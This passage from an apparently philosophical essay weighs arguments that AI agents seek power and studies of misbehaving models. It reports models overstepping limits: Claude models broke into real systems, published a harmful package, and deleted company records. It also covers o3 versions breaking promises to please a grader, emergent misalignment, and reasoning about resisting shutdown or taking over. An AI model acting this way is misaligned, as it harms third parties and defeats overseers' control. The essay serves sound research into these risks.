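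Readers raised two objections under *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper that Gallow posted online. One reader thought that comparing plans in pairs misses the point. In the tree, Sia is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, yet most possible Sias begin by waiting. Likewise, Sia might be equally likely to prefer either of any two detailed plans, while nearly all the *best* plans begin with better technology. The reader first imagined an agent that has a million turns to adjust the world and can use some of them to gain technology or resources. Gallow answered that he had no idea which of his biases would be stronger in that case, because more plans begin this way but they also leave more to chance. The reader then suggested a version meant to remove both biases, in which the agent knows what every action will do, always has the same number of actions to choose from, and can use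 one turn to make each later adjustment ten times larger.

The even odds between pairs don't settle how most good plans begin. But in the second version, the agent needs only one of its million turns to get the new technology. If it needed 950,000, it could change the world less with the technology than without it. Whether resources are worth pursuing depends on how many turns it takes to get them, which we can't infer from the agent's desires being random.

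Another reader objected to the assumption that scores are independent, because agents will probably value similar outcomes similarly. The grass counter, for example, would presumably be at least as pleased with 800,001 blades as with 800,000. Most of Gallow's randomly chosen agents would have no such pattern in their desires and might love one total and hate the next. An agent that always wants more of something has a clearer use for resources than most of Gallow's agents do.

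### Power as a range of possible results

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, is more sympathetic to the thesis. Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence how likely various outcomes are, so an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities. He assumes that the agent scores outcomes, chooses whatever has the highest expected score, and isn't indifferent to everything. He also assumes that the scores are as likely to belong to one outcome as to another and that no pattern of scores is ruled out in advance. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the scores are independent.

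Suppose we change the tree so that prize A is still available after waiting. An agent that waits can then choose any of the four prizes, while one that doesn't can only get A. On Tarsney's account, a random agent is more likely than not to choose an option that offers everything the alternative does and more. If each prize is equally likely to be the agent's one favourite, three agents in four want B, C or D and will wait. The rest want A and don't mind when they get it. If they decide by tossing a coin, 7 agents in 8 wait on average.

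Gallow would get a slightly different answer, because he counts "A now" and "A after waiting" as different outcomes, since Sia might care about the wait. That makes five outcomes. Sia takes A at once only if it likes "A now" best, so it has a four-in-five chance of waiting. The two philosophers disagree less about this tree than their conclusions suggest.

Tarsney has a stronger result for resources that help with everything. Suppose a poor agent can pick any of the four prizes and have a 40 per cent chance of getting it, with a 20 per cent chance of getting each of the others. For a rich agent, the chances are 70 per cent and 10 per cent. Any agent that prefers some prizes to others would rather be rich, and would make some sacrifice or take some risk to become rich. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power are roughly like this. Survival is also a form of power, because a living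 agent can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died.

Real choices rarely offer more of everything, however. Suppose an agent can either rule out one prize, leaving an equal chance of the other three, or raise the chance of one prize to a half, leaving a one-in-six chance of each of the others. Neither position gives more power in every respect, and the better one depends on the agent's tastes:

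| The agent's tastes | Chance of a prize it likes if it rules one out | Chance of a prize it likes if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: likes three of the four prizes | Certain | 5 in 6 |
| Hard to please: likes only one | 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 |

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which of the two random agents will tend to choose. To make that prediction, we would first have to know something about the agents' goals.

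His results are more useful if an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost anything it likes. That would tempt most agents unless they were already doing very well or the attempt meant giving up too much. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an AI could take over the world easily and in many different ways, it would hardly need to worry about failure, and it could probably find a way that didn't violate its scruples. Even a weak use for power might then be enough reason to take over, though it wouldn't be if the AI had many rivals and grabbing power were dangerous.

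Tarsney also doesn't assume that one agent's power has to come at another's expense. If five friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, all five have complete power over the toppings. They would compete for power only if they wanted different pizzas and stopped giving way.

### From most goals to likely goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open is the best policy for most ways of assigning rewards. They prove this by swapping rewards between outcomes. Suppose an agent can take prize A now or wait and then choose between prizes B, C and D. If A gives a reward of 3 and the others give 1 each, the agent takes A. If we swap the rewards for A and B, it waits. The large reward can go to any of the four prizes, and the agent waits in three of those cases. A switched-off agent has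 no further options, so being switched off is like taking prize A, and most assignments of rewards favour avoiding it.

Thorstad thinks this falls well short of showing that AI systems would try to disempower humanity, since an agent might resist being switched off without wanting to rule anyone. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By Turner and colleagues' method of counting, most agents would choose Dreamland because it contains so many options. If they would, giving them a Dreamland would be an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because they could see that its options are all much alike, then the number of options is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

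Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the numbers, but it doesn't follow that he might easily have grown up wanting to rob her. The values an agent is likely to have depend on how it acquires them, and he thinks a capable system with reasonable training would be unlikely to end up with catastrophic ones.

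This is a good objection to inferring what a real agent will probably want from what most imaginable agents would want, but it doesn't help if we already know that an agent has a grasping goal. An agent that wants as much grass counted as possible has a use for machines, whatever most other possible agents would want. Thorstad's bank example is also less reassuring about such an agent, because his other concerns kept him from robbing the bank, and an agent that cared only about counting grass would have no other concerns.

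*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem of counting goals by arguing directly from assumptions about what an agent needs in order to persist. But it concedes that knowing which way an agent's interests push it, without knowing how strongly, gives us "an incentive, not a prediction". Tests of AI models, including some for resource-seeking, are better evidence of how strongly such incentives affect behavior in practice.

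### What calling the goal irrational adds

None of these results requires the agent's goal to be reasonable. Gallow gives outcomes random scores, and Turner and colleagues swap the rewards without asking whether the new arrangement makes sense. Tarsney states that his main assumption is about instrumental rationality, and that it is "compatible with any ranking of final outcomes". Sensible and senseless goals can both call for a great deal or for very little:

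| Final goal | Would many people call it senseless? | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible | No | A trip to the shop |
| Provide as many meals as possible in 100 days | No | Money and a machine |
| Enjoy counting grass in person | Yes | Enough money to live on |
| Have as much grass as possible counted in 100 days | Yes | Money and a machine |

The results do depend on another kind of rationality. Tarsney's agents have coherent preferences and are certain that these won't change. Parfit's man fits this description if he stays indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even when Tuesday comes, and he will want money for anaesthetic for the other six days. If his indifference lapses every Tuesday, the results don't cover him, and he may spend his savings on moving appointments back and forth. To predict which he will do, we need to know whether his preferences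 are stable, not just that they are irrational.

Suppose we know how much would satisfy an agent, how far ahead it looks, what else it cares about, how it feels about seeking power, and what its chances and alternatives are. Learning that its goal is irrational in Parfit's sense would then give us no reason to change our forecast of how many resources it will seek. If we know less, the goal's irrationality might be a clue, but it could suggest that the agent will seek either fewer resources or more. A person with a senseless goal may be too confused to save any money, or so devoted to the goal that none of the usual attachments, such as friends or a quiet life, holds them back.

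An agent whose goal seems senseless to everyone else may also have more reason to gather resources of its own, because others may refuse to help it. If the neighbour won't lend the grass counter a machine, the grass counter has to buy one, steal one, or lie about why it wants one.

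## What AI systems with bad or arbitrary goals have been able to do

It is easier to test whether an agent with a senseless goal can be capable in AI systems than in people, because engineers decide what to train an AI system on. An ideal experiment would give two copies of one system different final goals, one sensible and one senseless, and compare their skill at many tasks, including raising money and persuading people. The experiments so far fall short of this because some of the systems may have no final goal, others have aims that are harmful but not senseless, and researchers haven't always measured a system's skill separately from its conduct.

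### Skill at whatever earns a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earned the most. Dung points out that engineers can train a program to be excellent at earning almost any reward, however pointless. There are some exceptions, such as rewards that come too rarely for the program to learn from. But he thinks that success with so many different rewards gives some reason to believe that skill and final goals are independent in systems trained this way. To show otherwise, an opponent would have to find abilities that a system can't learn unless it has particular final goals.

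Some early game-playing programs found a flaw in a game's scoring and exploited it, for example by moving in circles indefinitely to collect points. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Moving in circles for points is about as senseless as counting grass, if it can be called the program's final goal. Dung is willing to call it that, because he uses "goal" to mean a pattern in what a system does. However, these programs' skill was usually measured only by the score itself, so we can learn little from them about whether a strange goal would have made them worse at anything else.

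Dung also suggests that the reward determines the system's final goal, which isn't always true. In another of Thorstad's examples, engineers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to collect keys as well. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests, though nobody had chosen key-collecting as its goal. This makes it harder to know what goal a trained system has, but it hardly helps Dung's opponents, since the agent was still good at finding keys.

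Dung himself states the argument's main limit, which is that we don't know whether engineers could use just any reward to train a system that can handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks. A program rewarded only for counting grass in one park would learn about grass and perhaps lawnmowers, but it might never learn enough about money to buy a counting machine. If broad ability requires rewards for many different achievements, that requirement indirectly limits which goals a broadly able system is likely to have.

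Makers of language models avoid part of this difficulty by training in stages. A model first gains broad knowledge of the world by learning to predict an enormous amount of text, and its makers then use reinforcement learning to shape how it behaves. Dung is unsure how far his argument applies to systems trained by methods other than reinforcement learning, and some philosophers deny that a system that has only learned to predict can have goals. But because the model gains its broad ability first, researchers can take a capable model, change how it behaves, and test whether it remains capable.

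### Bad conduct and test scores

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, giving it a short course of extra training on computer code with security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" describes goals or conduct that an AI system's makers don't want.

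The effect is real but appears in only some models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 models that anyone can download and modify. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated the comparison with a different random starting point. Only two of the 12 became clearly worse in both comparisons, and those two were very large. In one test, the models had to finish a sentence about what they would do if someone they trusted betrayed them. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on insecure code completed the sentence by tracking the person down with a gun, while the copy trained on secure code completed it by ending the friendship.

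Schreiber and Goldstein also checked the models at intervals during training. On average, the models that went bad had learned 93 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code before their answers to other questions got worse. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all of it after 8 of the 40 steps. So the models didn't need the violent attitudes to acquire the skill, and they didn't lose the skill when they acquired the attitudes. This is the kind of comparison we want, but the skill is narrow, and the models practised it directly throughout training.

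Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured ability more broadly. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 sets of bad examples, such as incorrect financial advice. They then gave the models 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out items on the same subject as the training. For 12 of the 13 sets, they also trained copies on the same questions with good answers, and these copies hardly got worse. They measured ability with three tests unrelated to morals, which covered science questions, school mathematics problems and following instructions.

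The table shows the increase in misconduct after training as a share of the largest increase possible, averaged over all 13 sets of bad examples. A model that misbehaved in 20 per cent of its answers before training and 60 per cent afterwards would score 0.5, because its rate rose by 40 points out of a possible 80.

| Model | Rise in misconduct | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
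|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B all behaved much worse but did about as well as before on the ability tests. Ministral-3-14B behaved worst, but its loss of ability may explain part of the change, because a model that knows less also gives more false answers. Qwen3.8-27B may have stayed the same only because its unusual design let the extra training reach just part of the model.

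The last column gives more support to the view that bad conduct and weakness go together. Every model gave fewer coherent answers, and a model that is incoherent in a quarter more of its answers would plan poorly. Domingues and colleagues think the incoherence is a side effect of fine-tuning, because it doesn't closely track misconduct. For example, Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence, but its misconduct rose only moderately. The misconduct scores exclude incoherent answers, so they describe only how the models behaved when they were coherent.

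These models probably had no final goal. Telling one user to electrocute himself and flattering the next don't obviously serve a single end. If one bad goal caused all the misconduct, we would expect models that misbehaved equally often to misbehave in similar ways. But when Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's questions, the models in 68 per cent of the pairs differed considerably on at least one kind of misconduct. Some researchers think that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character the model had already learned from its training data. If so, the model may not have the character's goals, just as an actor playing a murderer doesn't want anyone dead, but it could still do harm in that role if someone gave it the means.

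Someone who thinks that reason condemns cruelty would call the conduct irrational, while a follower of Hume would only call it vicious. The ability tests were also short, and a model can do well on school mathematics without being able to organise anything. At most, the experiment shows that training can make a system's conduct much worse while leaving its knowledge and reasoning roughly unchanged.

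### Whether language models have stable preferences

To have a goal, a system must at least prefer some outcomes to others fairly consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for such consistency. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. They then looked for cycles in the models' preferences like those that let a rival run a money pump.

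If a model answered at random, a quarter of all groups of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fewer cycles, and their attitudes to gambles came closer to what expected utility theory requires. MMLU measures ability separately from preferences, so these results show that ability and coherence increased together in these models.

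Some of the preferences were very odd. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up roughly 10 lives in the United States to save one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Someone who agrees with Parfit about Tuesdays could object that a person's nationality has no more bearing on how bad their death is than the day of the week has on how bad a pain is. Of the preferences found in these studies, the one about nationality is the closest to what a philosopher would call irrational in itself, and GPT-4o was among the more capable models at the time.

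These are stated preferences, though, and models may not act on them, just as people don't always do what they say in surveys. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save if a museum were on fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance, but an agent that departed from its ranking in more than a third of its choices would pursue any goal unreliably. No one tested whether GPT-4o would follow its stated preferences about whose lives to save if it were running a real rescue service.

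One result suggests that greater ability doesn't always bring coherence. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and more money later, it discounted the future hyperbolically, as people often do, and larger models fitted this pattern better than smaller ones. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, but change their mind a year later, when the $1,000 is available immediately. So a model with hardly any cycles among its preferences can still be liable to reverse its plans.

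Larger models also had more similar preferences. If every goal were equally easy to combine with every level of ability in practice, we might expect capable models to differ more than this. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from much the same text. If so, the similarity is evidence about how companies now build language models, and a model trained on very different text might have very different preferences.

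### Working for the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* usually decides how much reward an answer earns. A model might come to care about what the grader rewards instead of what its users or makers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. This is hard because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its makers intend.

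To test whether a model cared about the grader's reward or its makers' wishes, the researchers used invented documents to give two copies of it opposite false beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor. If the model cared only about its makers' wishes, the copy that believed they valued honesty should have kept its promise more often.

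The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a separate experiment on coding habits that hardly matter to anyone, such as which quotation marks to use, the o3 versions also increasingly followed the grader.

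A few of the examples look senseless. One user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one because information attached to the request revealed that a grader would reward even numbers. Another version added irrelevant code to its work because a hidden file checked for it. Højmark and colleagues picked these cases because they were striking, so we can't tell from them how common such behaviour is.

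A model that tries to please a grader might value high marks for their own sake, as a final goal, or want them as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. The experiment doesn't show which. In the first case, many people would call the model's goal pointless, and some philosophers might call it irrational. In the second, we would have to know the model's further goal before we could judge it the same way.

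The study measured whom the models sided with, not how capable they were. But the researchers' explanation for why reward-seeking is hard to remove also bears on capability. A competent reward-seeker can score as well in training as a model with the goals its makers intended, so training can't penalise it. Its peculiar goal therefore need not make it worse at the tasks its makers use to judge it. Without a grader, it might have nothing to aim at, and it is hard to predict whether it would then become idle, carry on as before or look for a grader.

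The finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, whose makers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a middle position. It describes the misconduct of current systems, such as training on the questions they will be tested on or playing down problems with their work, as "still somewhat incoherent" but more and more like an effort to score well.

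### How a pointless trait can spread

Training can strengthen a trait that doesn't help a system succeed. Suppose a model gives long answers half the time. Its long answers are right 60 per cent of the time and its short ones 40 per cent, only because it tends to write more when it knows the subject. If training adjusts the share of each kind of answer in proportion to how often it is right, long answers will rise from 50 to 60 per cent of the total, even though their length didn't make them right.

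*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, the equation is:

change in the average level of a trait = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

Covariance measures how much two things rise and fall together. In the example, dividing the covariance of 0.05 by the average reward of 0.5 gives the rise of 0.1. In a simulation with a small, fixed set of possible answers, traits correlated with reward became more common and traits correlated with failure became rarer, as the equation predicts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

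These traits are features of a model's writing or internal activity, and answer length isn't a final goal. But if goals spread in the same way, a system could pick up an arbitrary goal while becoming capable, just because that goal happened to accompany success. Finding a senseless goal in a system would then not show that its training had failed in other respects.

The variety of the training may matter too. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very rare at first. If there are ten kinds of task, each with its own winning habit, training strengthens each habit only when its own kind of task comes up, but all ten kinds strengthen the strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Varied training is also a natural way to give a system broad ability. If the model is right, the answer to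 Dung's open question may be that broad ability might require many different rewards, yet those rewards might favour the single, rather empty goal of getting rewarded.

### Steady failures and erratic ones

The best evidence that present systems are poor at pursuing *any* goal comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether models that fail do so consistently, as if they were aiming at the wrong thing, or in a different way each time. To find out, they split a model's errors into two parts:

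error = bias² + variance

Suppose a lawn has 100 blades of grass. One counter always reports 90. Another reports 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first counter's error is all bias, because its average report is 10 too low. The second counter's average report is exactly right, so its error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance its *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first counter and 1 for the second.

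Researchers gave models from 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, tests of knowledge, programming tasks and questions about safety. For most of these, they collected at least 30 attempts. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance across attempts. This was true even among a model's attempts at the same question, where the longer half were about as accurate as the shorter half but much more erratic.

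Larger models in one family made fewer errors overall. The errors they still made were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got bigger, their aim improved faster than their reliability in reaching that point. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI systems to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and think consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely.

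If small mistakes pile up, long plans will fail. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of a ruinous mistake at each step has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps. But this would hold back an agent that cooked for the hungry as much as one that counted grass, so it doesn't show that senseless goals make an agent weak. An agent that can notice its mistakes and try again will also have better odds than these. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts made a model steadier, though they point out that an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions.

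The study also provides little evidence about systems with bad goals. Its tasks had correct answers, and the researchers don't think training rewarded the models for the wrong thing to any important extent. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. Even a consistent error isn't necessarily evidence of a goal, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may have a false belief about chemistry. The researchers measured ability by accuracy, but the models weren't pursuing anything that a philosopher would condemn.

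### Reckless and effective

An incident from 2026 shows how long a newer system can keep to a plan. Anthropic was testing its Claude models on exercises that required breaking into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had then broken into real systems.

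In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address. Many email providers required a phone number, so it looked for a way to pay for one and searched for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, apparently because security companies were checking new software. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but the run lasted nearly 1,900 actions.

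Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The model kept deciding that the internet around it was a simulation, and treated signs that the internet was real as proof of how elaborate the simulation was. It was capable of reading the evidence, since other copies of it, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. It misjudged only whether anyone would get hurt, and its judgement about accounts, passwords and software was still good enough to get it into a company's database.

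This case counts against the idea that a serious failure to respond to reasons spoils an agent's planning in general. However, the model's final goal wasn't senseless. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond completing the exercise, and trying to solve a puzzle that someone has set isn't irrational. People could call the model unreasonable for being willing to risk so much harm to solve a puzzle. The break-in was difficult enough to show that the model was competent without a separate test of ability.

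The bias may still have hurt the model's performance. At one point it considered whether a payment service might have a button for simulating payments. Looking for one would be reasonable in a simulation but a waste of time on the real internet. The model was still preparing another package when its time ran out, so it seems it never found the hidden text. A false belief can make an agent less effective at reaching its goal without making it any safer for the people in its way.

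In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, whose name happened to resemble the fictional company's. But it assumed that the target was part of the exercise, and it downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

### Sound moral answers

Some people take comfort from how well language models talk about morality. An old worry about AI is that a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible might give everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone to speed up the research, it refused and gave good moral reasons. He also argues that a model that has learned from text on nearly every subject is much less likely than a simple game-playing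 agent to confuse keys with chests.

This is evidence that language models have a lot of moral knowledge and usually read an instruction as a sensible person would. The cancer story depends on a system that is brilliant at medicine but takes its orders absurdly literally, and current models are not like that. Anyone who expects capable AI systems to have crude goals because programmers will specify them crudely needs to account for this.

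But GPT-4o was only describing what it would do, and models don't always act on their moral judgements. Anthropic reports that another of its models, Claude Fable 5, fixed prices with competitors in a simulated business after calling price-fixing unethical. During its break-in, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading its package to the real PyPI would not be okay, then decided that the site was probably simulated and carried on. Højmark and colleagues report that some of the o3 versions broke their promises even though their reasoning acknowledged the conflict. These cases fit Dung's view that a system can be good at moral reasoning without its goals changing to match.

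Moral knowledge does sometimes affect what a model does, though. When Anthropic's researchers replayed part of the incident and told Mythos 5 that its target was on the real internet, it gave up its original way of uploading the package in every replay. An internal research model that had broken into other companies' accounts stopped as soon as it realised they were real, although in most replays it carried on. These models may have cared somewhat about not harming people but more about finishing the task, or they may only have been keeping to the limits of the exercise. Either would explain why they looked so hard for reasons to think nobody was at risk.

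There are also signs that models behave better as they become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. In Domingues and colleagues' experiment, the two most recent models got worse the least. When Anthropic ran a simulated version of its exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

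We can't conclude that intelligence makes these systems good, because their makers also work hard to improve their conduct. Anthropic found that adding more training aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning. In the o3 run, which left out such training, the model sided with its grader more as training continued. Conduct also differed between two models that Anthropic describes as roughly equal in ability. Its internal research model checked at length whether the internet was real and later admitted that its reasoning had been biased, while Mythos 5 did neither.
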